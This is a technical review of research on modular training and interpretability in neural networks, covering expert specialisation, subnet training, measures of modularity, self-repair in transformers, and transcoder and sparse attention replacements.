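Experts trained on separate subjects partly specialise by topic. In *FlexOlmo*, the router tends to send text on a subject to the matching expert, but it also often uses the public expert. The combination of experts changes from layer to layer, so the model does not use just one expert for a whole document.

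Joint training can weaken the match between experts and the subjects they were trained on. In *Branch-Train-MiX*, knowledge questions mostly went to the Wikipedia expert and programming problems to the code expert, but tokens from the school mathematics problems in GSM8K went mainly to the code expert and the original model. This pattern also depended on load balancing, an extra loss that penalizes uneven use of the experts. Without it, the router relied heavily on the mathematics expert and hardly used the code expert. In the shorter experiments, removing load balancing lowered the score on HumanEval, a programming test, from 27.4 to 19.5 and raised the GSM8K score from 29.8 to 34.6.

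Experts in an ordinary jointly trained mixture specialise partly by token type. *EMO* encourages specialisation by topic instead, using only the boundaries between documents. For a document of T tokens, it averages the router's probabilities pₜ over all tokens and selects the d experts with the highest averages:

D = the top d entries of (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_T) / T

Every token in the document must then choose its k experts from this pool D. All tokens use the same experts if the pool size d equals k, and the method becomes an ordinary mixture of experts if d equals the total number of experts. A document usually stays on one topic, so the restriction favours experts that are useful throughout it. The experts still train jointly, so topical specialisation does not require separate training.

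### Slices of one network

*Distributed Learning of Deep Neural Networks using Independent Subnet Training* (2019) introduced independent subnet training, which splits a single network across machines instead of copying it. In this original version, each machine trains a different part of the network, and the parts share no parameters. Merging requires no averaging because the machines only exchange the parameters they have updated.

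Each slice trains while the others are missing, so it has the same problem as a head trained alone. In the earlier two-head example, each head learned a weight of 1.5 instead of 1, which left 25% of the variance unexplained. Writing both heads back and repeating the procedure does not help. *Towards a Better Theoretical Understanding of Independent Subnetwork Training* (Shulgin and Richtárik, 2023) analyses the method on a quadratic model, the same kind of problem as this example.

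*TwIST* (Menezes, Su and colleagues, 2025) adapted the method to transformers and added a correction for missing parts. If a slice has N_sub of a layer's N_full parts, the layer's output is multiplied by √(N_full/N_sub). In the two-head example, this factor is √2, so each head learns a weight of 1.5/√2, or about 1.06, and the unexplained variance falls from 25% to 0.4%. But the correction works this well only because of the correlation chosen for the example. With uncorrelated inputs, each head would learn a weight of 0.71 and 8.6% of the variance would be unexplained, while training without the correction would be exact.

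The test started from the pretrained weights of GPT-2, an older language model with 124 million parameters. Each of four machines trained a random selection of attention heads and groups of neurons, redrawn every 15 batches. All machines trained the first two and last two layers in full, because splitting these layers severely hurts performance. Where several machines had trained the same parameters, the method averaged their values.

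Their main results are for slices of the finished model. A slice with a random half of the heads and neurons had a perplexity of 21.3 on WikiText-103, compared with 176.7 for a random half of an ordinarily trained model. Performance varied little between random choices of heads, which suggests that the heads became interchangeable and did not take on separate roles.

Menezes and colleagues found that using more heads after training than during it usually preserved or improved perplexity, which is some evidence that the slices also work together. However, the slices started from a model already trained end to end, and no selection lasted longer than 15 batches.

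### Training slices from scratch

Singh, Khalid and colleagues (2025), in *Model Parallelism With Subnetwork Data Parallelism*, pretrained language models from scratch on eight machines, each of which kept the same subset of the layers or heads throughout training. The subsets differed but overlapped, and the machines averaged their gradients for shared parts at every step. This is much closer to joint training than merging the parts once at the end.

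In a model of 500 million parameters, each machine trained 12 of the 24 layers. The final validation loss was 2.72, compared with 2.73 for ordinary training, and peak memory per machine was 40% lower. In a model of 1.1 billion parameters, each machine trained 22 of 32 layers. The loss was 2.437, compared with 2.452, and memory fell by 28%. Splitting the heads instead of the layers gave a similar loss of 2.434.

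These comparisons hold computation equal, while most tests of gradient-isolated blocks hold the number of tokens equal. The runs with 22 of 32 layers took almost the same total time as ordinary training but about 45% more steps, so they used more text. With equal amounts of text, the sliced models would probably do worse.

The approach fails when the slices become too small. Singh and colleagues trained an image classifier with eight residual blocks on CIFAR-10, where ordinary training reached 92.5% accuracy. They compared removing whole blocks from each machine, removing channels within the layers, and running the whole network on every machine but updating only some blocks.

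| Share trained on each machine | Blocks removed | Channels removed | All blocks run, some updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7/8 | 93.2% | 92.8% | 92.1% |
| 5/8 | 89.5% | 92.5% | 90.2% |
| 4/8 | 84.7% | 91.5% | 88.8% |
| 3/8 | 42.7% | 22.6% | 87.9% |

Part of the collapse may come from blocks that never train together. Eight blocks form 28 pairs, but eight machines with three blocks each can cover at most 24 of them. A network of three blocks also processes its input very differently from one of eight. The collapse with missing channels depends more on the training settings. A different learning-rate schedule raised accuracy at 3/8 from 22.6% to 80.9% with missing channels, but accuracy with missing blocks stayed near 40% under both schedules.

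Running the whole network on each machine prevents the collapse because each part trains with all the others present, even though each machine updates only some of them. FlexOlmo's frozen public expert plays a similar role on a smaller scale. Holding the whole network takes more memory than holding only a slice. Parameters, gradients and optimiser values take 16 bytes per parameter of the full network in ordinary training, 6 when a machine holds only three-eighths of the network, and 8.5 when it holds the whole network but updates only three-eighths.

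## Whether local supervision makes a transformer more modular

Experts trained separately can work together fairly well, but this does not show whether each part of a network has its own job. People who hope to understand a network one part at a time need the parts to have distinct jobs. *Engineering Verifiable Modularity in Transformers via Per-Layer Supervision* (Kerce, 2026) makes the most direct claim that losses at inner layers produce such parts. In a small transformer with a prediction loss at every layer, removing attention heads had 5 to 23 times as much effect as in an otherwise identical model with only the final loss. The evidence is weaker than these ratios suggest, and whether it shows modularity at all depends on how modularity is defined.

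### Three meanings of "modular"

A network is structurally modular if its weights or activations form clusters, with strong links inside each cluster and weak links between them. It is functionally modular if removing a part harms one ability without harming the others. It is compositionally modular if an engineer can train or replace a part separately and the rest of the network still works with it.

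Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, measure structure with a quantity they call clusterability. Take the matrix W of weights between two layers of neurons, and sort the neurons on both sides into k clusters. Then

C = (sum of Wᵢⱼ² within clusters) / (sum of all Wᵢⱼ²)

With four neurons on each side and two equal clusters, 8 of the 16 weights lie within clusters. If every weight is 1, C is 8/16, or 0.5. If the eight weights between clusters shrink to 0.5, each contributes 0.25, and C rises to 8/10. For random weights in k equal clusters, C is about 1/k.

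For function, neuroscientists look for a double dissociation, in which damage to one brain region impairs one ability and spares a second, while damage to another region does the reverse. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, turn this into an index. Let s₁ be the drop in accuracy on task 1 after removing part 1, and s₂ the drop on task 2 after removing part 2. Let c₁ and c₂ be the collateral drops, meaning the damage each removal does to the other task. The double dissociation index is

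DDI = min(s₁, s₂) − max(c₁, c₂), or 0 if this is negative

Three imaginary networks show why the index subtracts collateral damage. The entries are drops in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Network | Remove part 1: task 1, task 2 | Remove part 2: task 1, task 2 | DDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant | 2, 1 | 1, 2 | 0.01 |
| Fragile | 40, 40 | 40, 40 | 0 |
| Modular | 40, 5 | 5, 40 | 0.35 |

The fragile network suffers 20 times as much damage as the redundant one but is no more modular.

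The score before any joint training measures composition. In Bick and colleagues' control experiment with copied attention sublayers, this score was only 1.8 points below the original model's.

A network can be modular in one of these senses and not in another:

- Bick and colleagues' sublayers are easy to replace, but each copies everything the original did. If the original did five jobs at once, so does the copy.
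- An induction head has a recognisable job, but it has nothing to learn from until another head supplies its input.
- Suppose two halves of a network share no connections, both learn every task, and the network adds their outputs. Clusterability is a perfect 1, yet removing either half harms every task.

The reverse of the last case, clear functions without visible clusters, is also possible and harder to notice.

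### The choice of basis

Suppose one task needs a quantity a and another needs b, and a layer stores them in two neurons:

n₁ = (a + b)/√2 and n₂ = (a − b)/√2

The two functions are completely separate, but they lie along directions that do not line up with individual neurons. The combination (n₁ + n₂)/√2 equals a, and (n₁ − n₂)/√2 equals b, so removing the first combination deletes a and leaves b untouched. Removing either neuron damages both tasks, which makes the layer look entangled when neurons are tested one at a time.

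Saha and colleagues search for such directions. They multiply a layer's activation vector by a learned matrix Q and divide the result into a block for each task and a block for everything else. To test the division, they zero one block, convert the vector back with the inverse of Q and run the rest of the network. They compare three kinds of Q. A permutation only sorts the neurons into groups, a rotation can also combine them, and a general invertible matrix can use directions that are not at right angles.

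Their strongest results come from recurrent networks of 256 neurons trained on 11 tasks from cognitive science, such as responding in the opposite direction to a stimulus or reporting which of two stimuli is stronger. In networks with the tanh activation function, removing neurons according to which task they responded to more gave an index of 0.00. A learned permutation raised it only to 0.08, but a rotation reached 0.37 and a general matrix 0.47. Networks with softplus instead of tanh scored 0.59 at the level of neurons. The same tasks can therefore produce modules that are aligned with neurons or rotated relative to them, depending on the activation function.

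In the softplus networks, the general invertible matrix scored slightly lower than the rotation, 0.70 against 0.73. Every rotation is an invertible matrix, so the search evidently does not always find the best division. A low score therefore does not prove that no division exists.

In language models, Saha and colleagues looked for separate directions for grammar and meaning. They tested whether a sentence's nearest neighbour in the "meaning" directions was a paraphrase, and whether its nearest neighbour in the "grammar" directions had the same structure. On a scale where 0 means both sets of directions do equally well, the advantage of the meaning directions rose from 0.16 with a permutation to 0.67 with a rotation, and that of the grammar directions rose from 0.33 to 0.85. This is weaker evidence of modularity than the tests on recurrent networks. Saha and colleagues removed nothing from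 the language models, so the results show that the two kinds of information are separable but not that the models use them separately. A more flexible Q can also more easily create a separation that the network does not use, although Saha and colleagues report control experiments that point to existing structure.

Tests that remove whole neurons or heads can therefore miss modularity. Heads are better units to remove than neurons, because each head works in a small subspace of the residual stream, but a function that several heads share would still look entangled.

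### Why removing a head often does little

Removing heads is also misleading when many of them can each do the same job. Removing any one then does little harm, even if it was doing the job. In Zsámboki and colleagues' counting model, for example, about half of the 16 heads had learned the whole task. *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (Michel, Levy and Neubig, 2019) found that most attention heads in trained models are dispensable at test time, and *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (Voita and colleagues, 2019) similarly found that a few specialised heads perform the critical functions.

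Transformers can also compensate actively. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied this in a language model of 7 billion parameters, using prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They measured each layer's importance in two ways:

1. For the direct effect, they applied the model's final readout to what the layer wrote into the residual stream, to see how much it raised the score of the model's top answer.
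2. For the total effect, they replaced the layer's output with its output on a different prompt, let the rest of the model run, and measured how far the answer's score fell.

The total effect should normally be at least as large as the direct effect, since removing a layer also removes its output from the input to later layers. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller.

To find out why, McGrath and colleagues removed one attention sublayer at a time and remeasured the direct effects of all the other sublayers. In their examples, a later attention sublayer contributed much more than before. Some later feed-forward sublayers, which normally lower the score of the top answer, also lowered it less. Suppose, for illustration, that attention in layer 18 adds 3 points to the score of "baseball". When that sublayer is removed, attention in layer 20 adds 1 point more than usual and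 the later feed-forward sublayers subtract 1 point less, so the score falls by only 1 point instead of 3.

McGrath and colleagues call this the Hydra effect, also known as self-repair. It occurred even though the model was trained without dropout, which might be expected to cause it. The repair was only partial, and it was local, with most other attention sublayers hardly changing.

In an ordinary transformer, then, removing a part can do little damage even if that part contributes a lot. A training method that made ablation damage match a part's real contribution would help interpretability. Kerce argues that training with a loss at every layer does this.

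### Two six-layer models

Kerce trained two transformers with six layers, six heads per layer and a residual stream 384 numbers wide, on teaching material for schoolchildren. Both keep each token's original embedding in a separate stream that no layer can change, and both have gates that can turn a head's output down or off. The control learned only from the final prediction. The other model also made a prediction after each inner layer, through the same readout, and minimised

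L₆ + 0.1 · (⅙L₁ + ²⁄₆L₂ + ³⁄₆L₃ + ⁴⁄₆L₄ + ⅚L₅)

Together, the five inner losses have a quarter of the weight of the final loss. The reasoning is that a layer with no loss of its own can leave work to later layers, so that several layers end up with redundant versions of the same function. A loss at every layer should push each one to make progress by itself.

In the tests, Kerce zeroed pairs of heads in the last layer. Kerce had labelled one pair "entity heads", because they attend to mentions of people and things, and another pair "anchor heads", because they attend to grammatical landmarks. The three tasks were keeping a word's capitalisation consistent with the context, choosing a pronoun of the right gender, and working out what a pronoun refers to in Winograd sentences, which takes knowledge of the world. The table gives the average change Kerce reports in the probability of the right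 answer.

| Task | Cases | Heads removed | Loss at every layer | Control | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalisation | 8 | Entity | −11.4% | −2.1% | 5.4 |
| Gender | 16 | Anchor | −2.0% | −0.3% | 6.7 |
| Winograd | 50 | Entity | +1.15% | +0.05% | 23 |

Kerce also varied the strength of the entity heads' attention from 0 to 1.5 times normal. Capitalisation changed smoothly in both models, but its range was about four times as wide in the model with inner losses. Kerce concludes that the inner losses expose modular structure that ordinary training hides.

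### How well the ratios hold up

The 23-fold ratio is the least reliable. It divides 1.15 (95% confidence interval −0.38 to 3.12) by 0.05 (−0.12 to 0.23). Both intervals include zero, so the true ratio could be almost anything. Both numbers are also positive, which means that removing the heads slightly improved the answers, if it had any effect.

The spread across the Winograd sentences is better evidence. The standard deviation of the change was 6.32 points with inner losses and 0.63 in the control. Fifty cases are enough to show that this tenfold difference is not just chance variation between sentences. Individual predictions depended more on these two heads in the model trained with inner losses than in the control.

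The capitalisation result is −11.4% in the table of results but −2.7% in a heat map of the same ablation. The control's figure also differs, at −2.1% in the table and −0.7% in the heat map. In the heat map, the capitalisation figure is about 4 times the control's. Kerce describes the 11.4% as a fall in accuracy, but with eight cases accuracy can only change in steps of 12.5 points. The table and the heat map may measure different things, but Kerce doesn't explain the difference.

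A more serious problem is that the tests remove the same numbered heads from both models. Heads in a layer have no natural order, so heads 5 and 6 of one model need not do the same job as heads 5 and 6 of another. If the control handles capitalisation with other heads, removing heads 5 and 6 would do little harm even if the control were just as modular. The heat map fits this explanation, since its largest effect is in the control, where removing the entity heads lowered performance on gender by 3.3%. Removing heads could therefore harm the control, and its "entity heads" may have been doing something else. Removing every head in turn from both models would have avoided the problem.

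Self-repair is also a weaker explanation for the control's small effects because the chosen layer is the last one. McGrath and colleagues found compensation in later attention sublayers, but here there are none, so only the last feed-forward sublayer and the final rescaling could compensate. Redundancy among heads or a poor choice of heads could also explain the small effects.

Kerce reports no validation losses and only one model of each kind. If the control gave the right answers a lower probability to begin with, that probability had less room to fall. Two models trained with identical settings but different random starting weights might also differ in how much they depend on a given pair of heads, and only repeated runs could rule this out as the explanation.

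### Less redundancy or a cleaner division of labour

Even if the larger effects are real, they could come from a network like the fragile one above, where removing any part harms everything. The double dissociation index can separate the two possibilities. In the heat map for the model with inner losses, removing the entity heads costs 2.7 points on capitalisation and 0.2 on gender, and removing the anchor heads costs 2.0 points on gender. The heat map seems to leave out the fourth number, the effect of the anchor heads on capitalisation. If that is no more than 0.2 points, the index is

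min(0.027, 0.020) − 0.002 = 0.018

and if it is larger, the index is lower. Using 11.4 instead of 2.7 makes no difference, because the smaller of the two intended effects sets the limit. For the control, the index is 0, since the collateral damage of 3.3 points exceeds both intended effects.

The comparison favours the inner losses, and the pattern is better evidence for modularity than the ratios are. But the difference is less than two percentage points, on tasks with 8 and 16 cases. The index here also uses changes in probability, while Saha and colleagues use changes in accuracy, so it is not directly comparable with theirs.

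Predictions also settled earlier in the model with inner losses, where 26% reached their final answer within the first two layers and stayed there, compared with 5% in the control. One would expect this from training every layer to use the readout. Like the inner predictions of SOLO's blocks, early settling makes the layers easier to read but does not show that they do different jobs.

The inner losses are auxiliary losses and no stop-gradient divides the layers, so the experiment does not test separate training. In both models, the heads in the last layer learn only from the final loss. Any changes in them result indirectly from changes in lower layers or in the readout that all the layers share.

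### What it costs to keep heads apart

Another approach is to build the separation into the architecture. *The Dual-Stream Transformer* (Kerce and Fox, 2026) uses two streams, one updated by attention and the other by the feed-forward sublayers, and restricts how heads exchange information. In the strictest version, the residual stream consists of six slices, and each head takes its values from its own slice and writes back only to that slice. It can still use the whole stream to decide where to attend. The same restriction can apply to the feed-forward sublayers. A milder version, called Kronecker mixing, lets heads exchange their vectors, each multiplied by a single number. A researcher can then read everything the heads exchange at that point directly from a 6 × 6 table of these numbers.

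*Interpretable-by-Design Transformers via Architectural Stream Independence* (Kerce and Fox, 2026) repeats part of the comparison on simple children's stories. It freezes the token stream, as Kerce's models do, and includes an ordinary transformer. The table gives validation losses, which are comparable only within a column.

| Design | Dual-Stream study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | not listed | 1.81 |
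| Two streams, heads mix freely | 2.42 | 1.84 |
| Two streams, Kronecker mixing in attention | 2.48 | not listed |
| Two streams, independent attention | 2.50 | 1.91 |
| Two streams, independent attention and feed-forward | 2.62 | 2.10 |

In the first study, Kerce and Fox report that loss increases by 2.5% with Kronecker mixing, 3.3% with independent attention and 7.9% when both sublayers are independent. The percentages make the effect look small. If the losses are in nats, as usual, the largest increase, from 2.42 to 2.62, raises perplexity by about 22%. These increases are also measured against a two-stream baseline. In a separate test, the two-stream design had a loss of 2.67, compared with 2.58 for a single stream.

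In the second study, full independence raises the loss by 0.29 nats over an ordinary transformer, which increases perplexity by about 34%. Part of this gap comes from size, because removing the connections between heads reduces the model from 22.2 million parameters to 13.4 million. Independent attention with ordinary feed-forward sublayers raises the loss by about 0.09 nats, or 10% in perplexity. Moon and colleagues' best four-block language model had a gap of 0.062 nats, though at a very different scale.

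Making the heads independent made those that resolve pronouns easier to find, because they were concentrated in two neighbouring layers, but hardly any better at the task. Kerce and Fox measured how often each head attended most to the word that a pronoun refers to. In the Dual-Stream study, the best independent head did so 48.3% of the time, while heads that mix freely did so about 25–30% of the time. But in the second study, the ordinary transformer's best head reached 46.9%.

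The second study also tested whether removing the heads that track position harms the model's use of meaning. In "Tim saw a key and a box. He used it", the model should attend more to the key than to the box, whichever comes last. Kerce and Fox suppressed the heads most sensitive to word order and measured the change in this preference as Cohen's d, the average change divided by the standard deviation. The effect was −0.30 in the ordinary transformer, −0.16 with independent attention and −0.67 with both sublayers independent.

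The last result is an example of structural modularity without functional modularity. The model with the strictest separation between heads had the most collateral damage, possibly because its heads could not share work and each had to handle both position and meaning.

The result for independent attention alone is less favourable than its small Cohen's d suggests. That model's preference for the key fell from 0.0058 to 0.0008, a loss of 86%, while the strictest model's fell from 0.0201 to 0.0068, a loss of 66%. Cohen's d was small for independent attention because its initial preference was very small compared with the variation between sentences. The tests also suppressed seven heads in one model, five in another and three in the ordinary transformer, so the damage was not equal.

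### A penalty on links between clusters

Golechha and colleagues train for structural modularity directly. They first checked whether it appears without encouragement, by searching for the best clusters in an ordinary image classifier. With two clusters, clusterability was about 0.6, barely above the 0.5 of random weights. They then trained networks end to end to minimise

cross-entropy − λ · C

where C is the clusterability of the chosen layers and λ, usually 40, sets its importance. The clusters do not have to be discovered. Neurons go into equal groups in the order in which they happen to be numbered, and training arranges the functions to fit.

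On CIFAR-10, different clusters handled different classes. Golechha and colleagues tested this by running the network with only one of its four clusters switched on, then with only that cluster switched off. One cluster could recognise deer by itself, and the network could no longer recognise them without it. Another did much the same for trucks. This is good evidence of functional modularity, because the same clusters were sufficient and necessary for particular classes.

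They also measured the size of the circuit for each class by deleting connections one after another as long as the network could still recognise the class. Circuits in the network without the penalty were 61.25% larger on average, ranging from 33% to 90% larger depending on the class. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they were about 38% larger on average.

Some of this reduction may come from sparsity alone. With four equal clusters, a clusterability near 1 means three-quarters of the weights in a layer are close to zero, which leaves fewer connections for any circuit to use. A network with equally few connections but no clusters would be a fairer comparison.

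The results for transformers are more limited. A one-layer transformer learned modular addition (addition that wraps around, like hours on a clock) perfectly while every component became completely clusterable. Golechha and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small on Wikipedia text, applying the penalty to the input matrices of the feed-forward sublayers. They then counted how many of the model's four clusters it needed for each example it had predicted correctly. Most examples needed only one or two, while a large share needed three or four in a model fine-tuned without the penalty. They did not measure circuit sizes in GPT-2 because the method takes too much compute for a model of that size.

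Golechha and colleagues report no loss of overall performance on the tasks they tried, and more than 95% accuracy on every class of CIFAR-10. For individual layers of GPT-2, however, they stopped raising clusterability once performance began to suffer, so these results show how far the penalty can raise clusterability without hurting performance, but not how much complete separation would hurt it. The input matrices could become more clusterable than the output matrices in every layer but the first. Kerce and Fox's losses suggest that full separation would considerably worsen a language model's performance, at least when it applies to both sublayers in every layer.

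### Separate training, architecture or penalty

The explicit penalty has the best support. The networks trained with and without it share an architecture, the penalty clearly changes the network's structure, and in the image classifier the resulting clusters also have distinct functions. But most of this evidence comes from small networks, and nobody tested whether the clusters would work in another network or could be trained separately.

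An architecture that keeps heads separate guarantees structural modularity but not distinct functions. Less obvious architectural choices can also matter. Changing the activation function alone determined whether Saha and colleagues found modules at the level of neurons. The evidence on whether losses at inner layers make a transformer more modular comes from a single pair of models, and the difference between them may depend on which heads Kerce removed.

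None of these experiments tests separate training, because in each one the final loss reaches every layer. There are reasons to doubt that separate training would divide the work more cleanly. A part trained alone does best by doing as much of the whole task as it can. In Moon and colleagues' gradient-isolated language models, the first block predicted the next token almost as well as the whole network, so removing a later block might do little harm. Menezes and colleagues trained random selections of heads together, and the heads became interchangeable instead of specialised. Experts do partly specialise by subject, but training on different data encourages them to differ, and the layers of a single model all train on the same data.

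A small extension of Kerce's experiment would test this directly. It would train three groups of models with the same architecture and data. The first would learn from the final loss alone, the second from losses at every layer with gradients flowing between layers, and the third from the same losses with a stop-gradient between layers. Each group would need several random initializations. Researchers would then have to remove each head in every model and compare the collateral damage as well as the intended effect.

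## Interpretable replacements trained one component at a time

Researchers can give a transformer interpretable parts after training by freezing the model and fitting a substitute for one attention or feed-forward sublayer at a time. Like the replacements that reduce the compute a model needs, the substitute has to reproduce the original sublayer's output. But it can be much wider than the original, as long as only a few of its parts are active on any token. Researchers hope that each part will then have one recognisable function.

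### Transcoders

A transcoder is a substitute for a feed-forward sublayer. The original neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so a transcoder uses a much larger set of units called features, often tens or hundreds of thousands. For an input vector x, it computes

z = ReLU(Ex + b) and ŷ = Dz + c

Here E, D, b and c are learned, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each entry of z is the activation of one feature. A feature has an input direction, which determines when it is active, and an output direction, which it adds to the residual stream. Researchers usually interpret a feature by looking at the passages on which it is most active.

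If y is the original sublayer's output, the local loss, as *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025) gives it, is

ℒ = ‖ŷ − y‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The second term is λ times the sum of the activations. A feature with an activation of 2 adds 2λ to this term, so activating it lowers the loss only if it reduces the squared error by more than 2λ. Many newer transcoders drop this penalty and keep only the most active features. In either case, transcoders for different layers can train in parallel.

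Sparse autoencoders use the same kind of features as transcoders, but they reconstruct their input vector instead of predicting a sublayer's output from it.

### One function in several heads

Attention is harder to take apart, because one function can span several heads while each of those heads also takes part in other functions. This is called attention superposition. The standard example is the skip-trigram, a pattern in which an earlier token and the current token together determine the next one. Suppose a layer has to complete "keep … in" with "mind", "keep … at" with "bay" and "keep … under" with "wraps". A head that attends fully to "keep" copies the same vector whichever token it attends from, so one head can't make all three predictions. Two heads can, if they change the scores of the three words like this:

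| Current token | Heads that attend to "keep" | mind | bay | wraps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| in | Head 1 | +3 | −3 | +2 |
| at | Head 2 | −3 | +3 | +2 |
| under | Both | 0 | 0 | +4 |

Each head by itself favours a word other than "wraps". "Wraps" ranks first only when both heads attend to "keep" and their effects on the other two words cancel, so studying either head alone would not reveal this function.

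A 2023 toy experiment tested a remedy called the gated attention block. The block is a wider attention sublayer in which each head's attention weight for each pair of positions is multiplied by a gate between 0 and 1. It is trained to reproduce the original sublayer's output, with a penalty that is lower for one open gate than for several half-open ones. The penalty discourages several heads from working on the same pair of positions.

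The original model had one layer and four heads, and had learned five skip-trigrams. Four of these each relied on a single head, while the fifth needed all four heads. In a gated block with eight heads, each skip-trigram relied on one head, and the prediction survived when any combination of the other heads was removed. But the experimenters knew how many functions there were and gave the block more heads than that. The method also targets this particular kind of superposition and cannot separate functions that span several layers.

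### Thousands of narrow heads

He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, applied the idea to real language models. Their substitute, Lorsa, replaces the 12 heads in each layer of Pythia-160M with about 6,000, of which 64 are active at each token. For Llama-3.1-8B, it replaces 32 heads with about 32,000, of which 128 are active. Each new head reads a single number from every position and writes along a single direction:

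zₕ = Σⱼ Aₕⱼ(vₕ · xⱼ), output = Σₕ zₕwₕ

Aₕⱼ is head h's attention to position j, vₕ is the direction the head reads, and wₕ is the direction it writes. The second sum includes only the heads with the largest z. The loss is the squared error against the original attention output.

The heads are not fully independent, because groups of 64 in Pythia and 128 in Llama share their queries and keys. Learning new attention patterns helped only a little. Lorsa left 11.3% of the variance in the attention output unexplained when the query and key weights started at random, and 12.4% when they were copied from the original heads and frozen.

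To measure interpretability, He and colleagues had GPT-4o explain each Lorsa head, then use the explanation to predict the head's behaviour on other text. They did the same for sparse autoencoder features. In 24 comparisons on Pythia, Lorsa scored significantly higher in 6 and significantly lower in 3, and the other 15 showed no significant difference. Each comparison used about 100 heads or features, so modest differences could have gone undetected.

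Many of the new heads are narrower versions of known ones. They include induction heads for particular tokens or for last names, and successor heads, which predict the next number in a sequence. Llama has a family of heads for arithmetic. On the prompt "36+62=", one head is active when the first number is from 27 to 43, another when it ends in 4, 5 or 6, and a third when it ends in 6, 7 or 8, so 36 is the only first number that meets all three conditions.

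He and colleagues also traced each Lorsa head in Pythia back to the original heads. About half came mainly from one original head, a quarter from two and the rest from three or more. (The main text gives the share spanning several heads as about 25%, but the detailed breakdown implies about half.) Some of this overlap may be plain duplication rather than superposition of the "wraps" kind. For example, one Lorsa induction head for the word "you" came about equally from two original heads that both already did induction.

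Many of the new heads are never active, and early attempts to find heads that work together across layers failed. After replacing both the attention and feed-forward sublayers of a two-layer transformer, He and colleagues did trace an induction circuit, but they found little else. Their group has since combined Lorsa with transcoders in Qwen3-1.7B, and readers can view the results on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring such features.

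### Anthropic's attention replacement layer

Anthropic's interpretability team also tried training a wide attention layer to reproduce the original layer's output. *Progress on Attention*, a 2025 update by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, describes the attempt and why they moved on from it. They ask readers to treat the update like preliminary results at a lab meeting.

Their layer did not restrict heads to one direction, since an induction head has to copy many kinds of information. It used a penalty on complexity instead:

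[N(W_QK) · N(W_OV)]^β, with β between ½ and 1

W_QK determines where a head attends, and W_OV determines what it moves. N is the nuclear norm, a measure of size that grows with the number of independent directions a matrix uses. If β = 0.75 and every direction has a strength of 1, two unrelated skip-trigrams have a total penalty of 1 + 1 = 2 in separate heads but (2 × 2)^0.75 ≈ 2.8 in one head, so the penalty favours splitting them. An induction head that matches on four directions and copies four others has a penalty of (4 × 4)^0.75 = 8. Splitting it into 16 one-direction heads would raise the total to 16, so it stays whole.

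The team found some heads for specific skip-trigrams and others that seemed to do induction, but the results were always messy. They thought poor optimisation was the most likely cause. The layer was hard to scale to many heads, and they had many possible losses and settings but no clear measure for choosing between them. They concluded that the approach could probably work, but not easily, and turned to simpler experiments on one question at a time.

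The most useful of these tests used multitoken transcoders, whose features move between positions using mixtures of the original heads' attention patterns. When Jermyn and colleagues restricted each feature to one head, the transcoder usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error, and the features looked less coherent. This is better evidence of superposition in real models than the toy example. In another test, a sparse autoencoder trained on the heads of two layers together needed about half as many active features as two separate autoencoders. Some functions therefore probably span layers as well as heads, and a substitute fitted to one layer can find only part of each of these functions.

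### Matching activations or matching predictions

A local loss treats every error in the output as equally important, even though later layers may ignore some of them. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, tested the alternative with sparse autoencoders in GPT-2 small. They inserted the autoencoder's output into the frozen model, ran the remaining layers and trained on

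KL(new predictions, original predictions) + φ‖z‖₁

A third version also penalised differences from the original activations in later layers. For the residual stream entering layer 6, they compared three autoencoders that did similar damage to the model's loss:

| Training | Active features per token | Features in use | Increase in loss, nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| End to end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
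| End to end, plus later activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

Local training needed 2.5 times as many active features as end-to-end training for the same loss, which implies that many of those features represent details that barely affect the predictions. Doubling the data for local training or using a larger dictionary did not noticeably help. End-to-end training took 2 to 3.5 times as long as local training.

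The drawback is that end-to-end training can reach the right prediction through different intermediate computations. The activations after the inserted autoencoder were much further from the original ones than with local training, and the autoencoder's features varied between random seeds. Adding a loss term that penalizes differences in the later activations kept most of the efficiency and brought those activations about as close to the originals as local training did.

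In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) measured how consistent transcoder features are across random seeds. They trained each kind of transcoder twice with different seeds, matched every feature to the closest one in the other run, and averaged the cosine similarities. The table includes cross-layer transcoders, whose features read from one layer but can write to that layer and all later ones.

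| | Local loss | End-to-end loss |
|---|---|---|
| One transcoder per layer | 0.81 | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer transcoders | 0.61 | 0.35 |

Locally trained features also seemed easier to interpret. In one test, a language model had to pick out an unrelated passage mixed in with passages that activated the same feature. Locally trained transcoders scored about as well as Bushnaq and colleagues' own method, which scored better than end-to-end transcoders. Braun and colleagues had found no loss of interpretability from end-to-end training, but they studied autoencoders and used a different test.

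### Neurons in disguise

Features may recur between runs because they copy the original model's neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found that many features in 13 publicly available transcoders read and write almost the same directions as a single original neuron. These features generally make up around half or more of all activations in late layers but are much rarer in early layers.

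Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that only these neuron features recur across seeds. Their results support this more strongly for smaller transcoders than for larger ones. With 32,000 features, 7,600 of the 9,800 recurring features matched neurons, compared with 10,500 of 22,000 with a million features.

They also tested whether accurate reconstruction leads to accurate predictions. For Gemma 3 4B, they kept only the most active neurons in each feed-forward sublayer and added a trained linear correction. The pruned neurons reconstructed the sublayer's output less accurately than transcoders but preserved the model's predictions better. The comparison favours the neurons because their correction was trained partly on the model's predictions. Still, the result agrees with Braun and colleagues' finding that training with a local loss uses features on details that matter little to the output.

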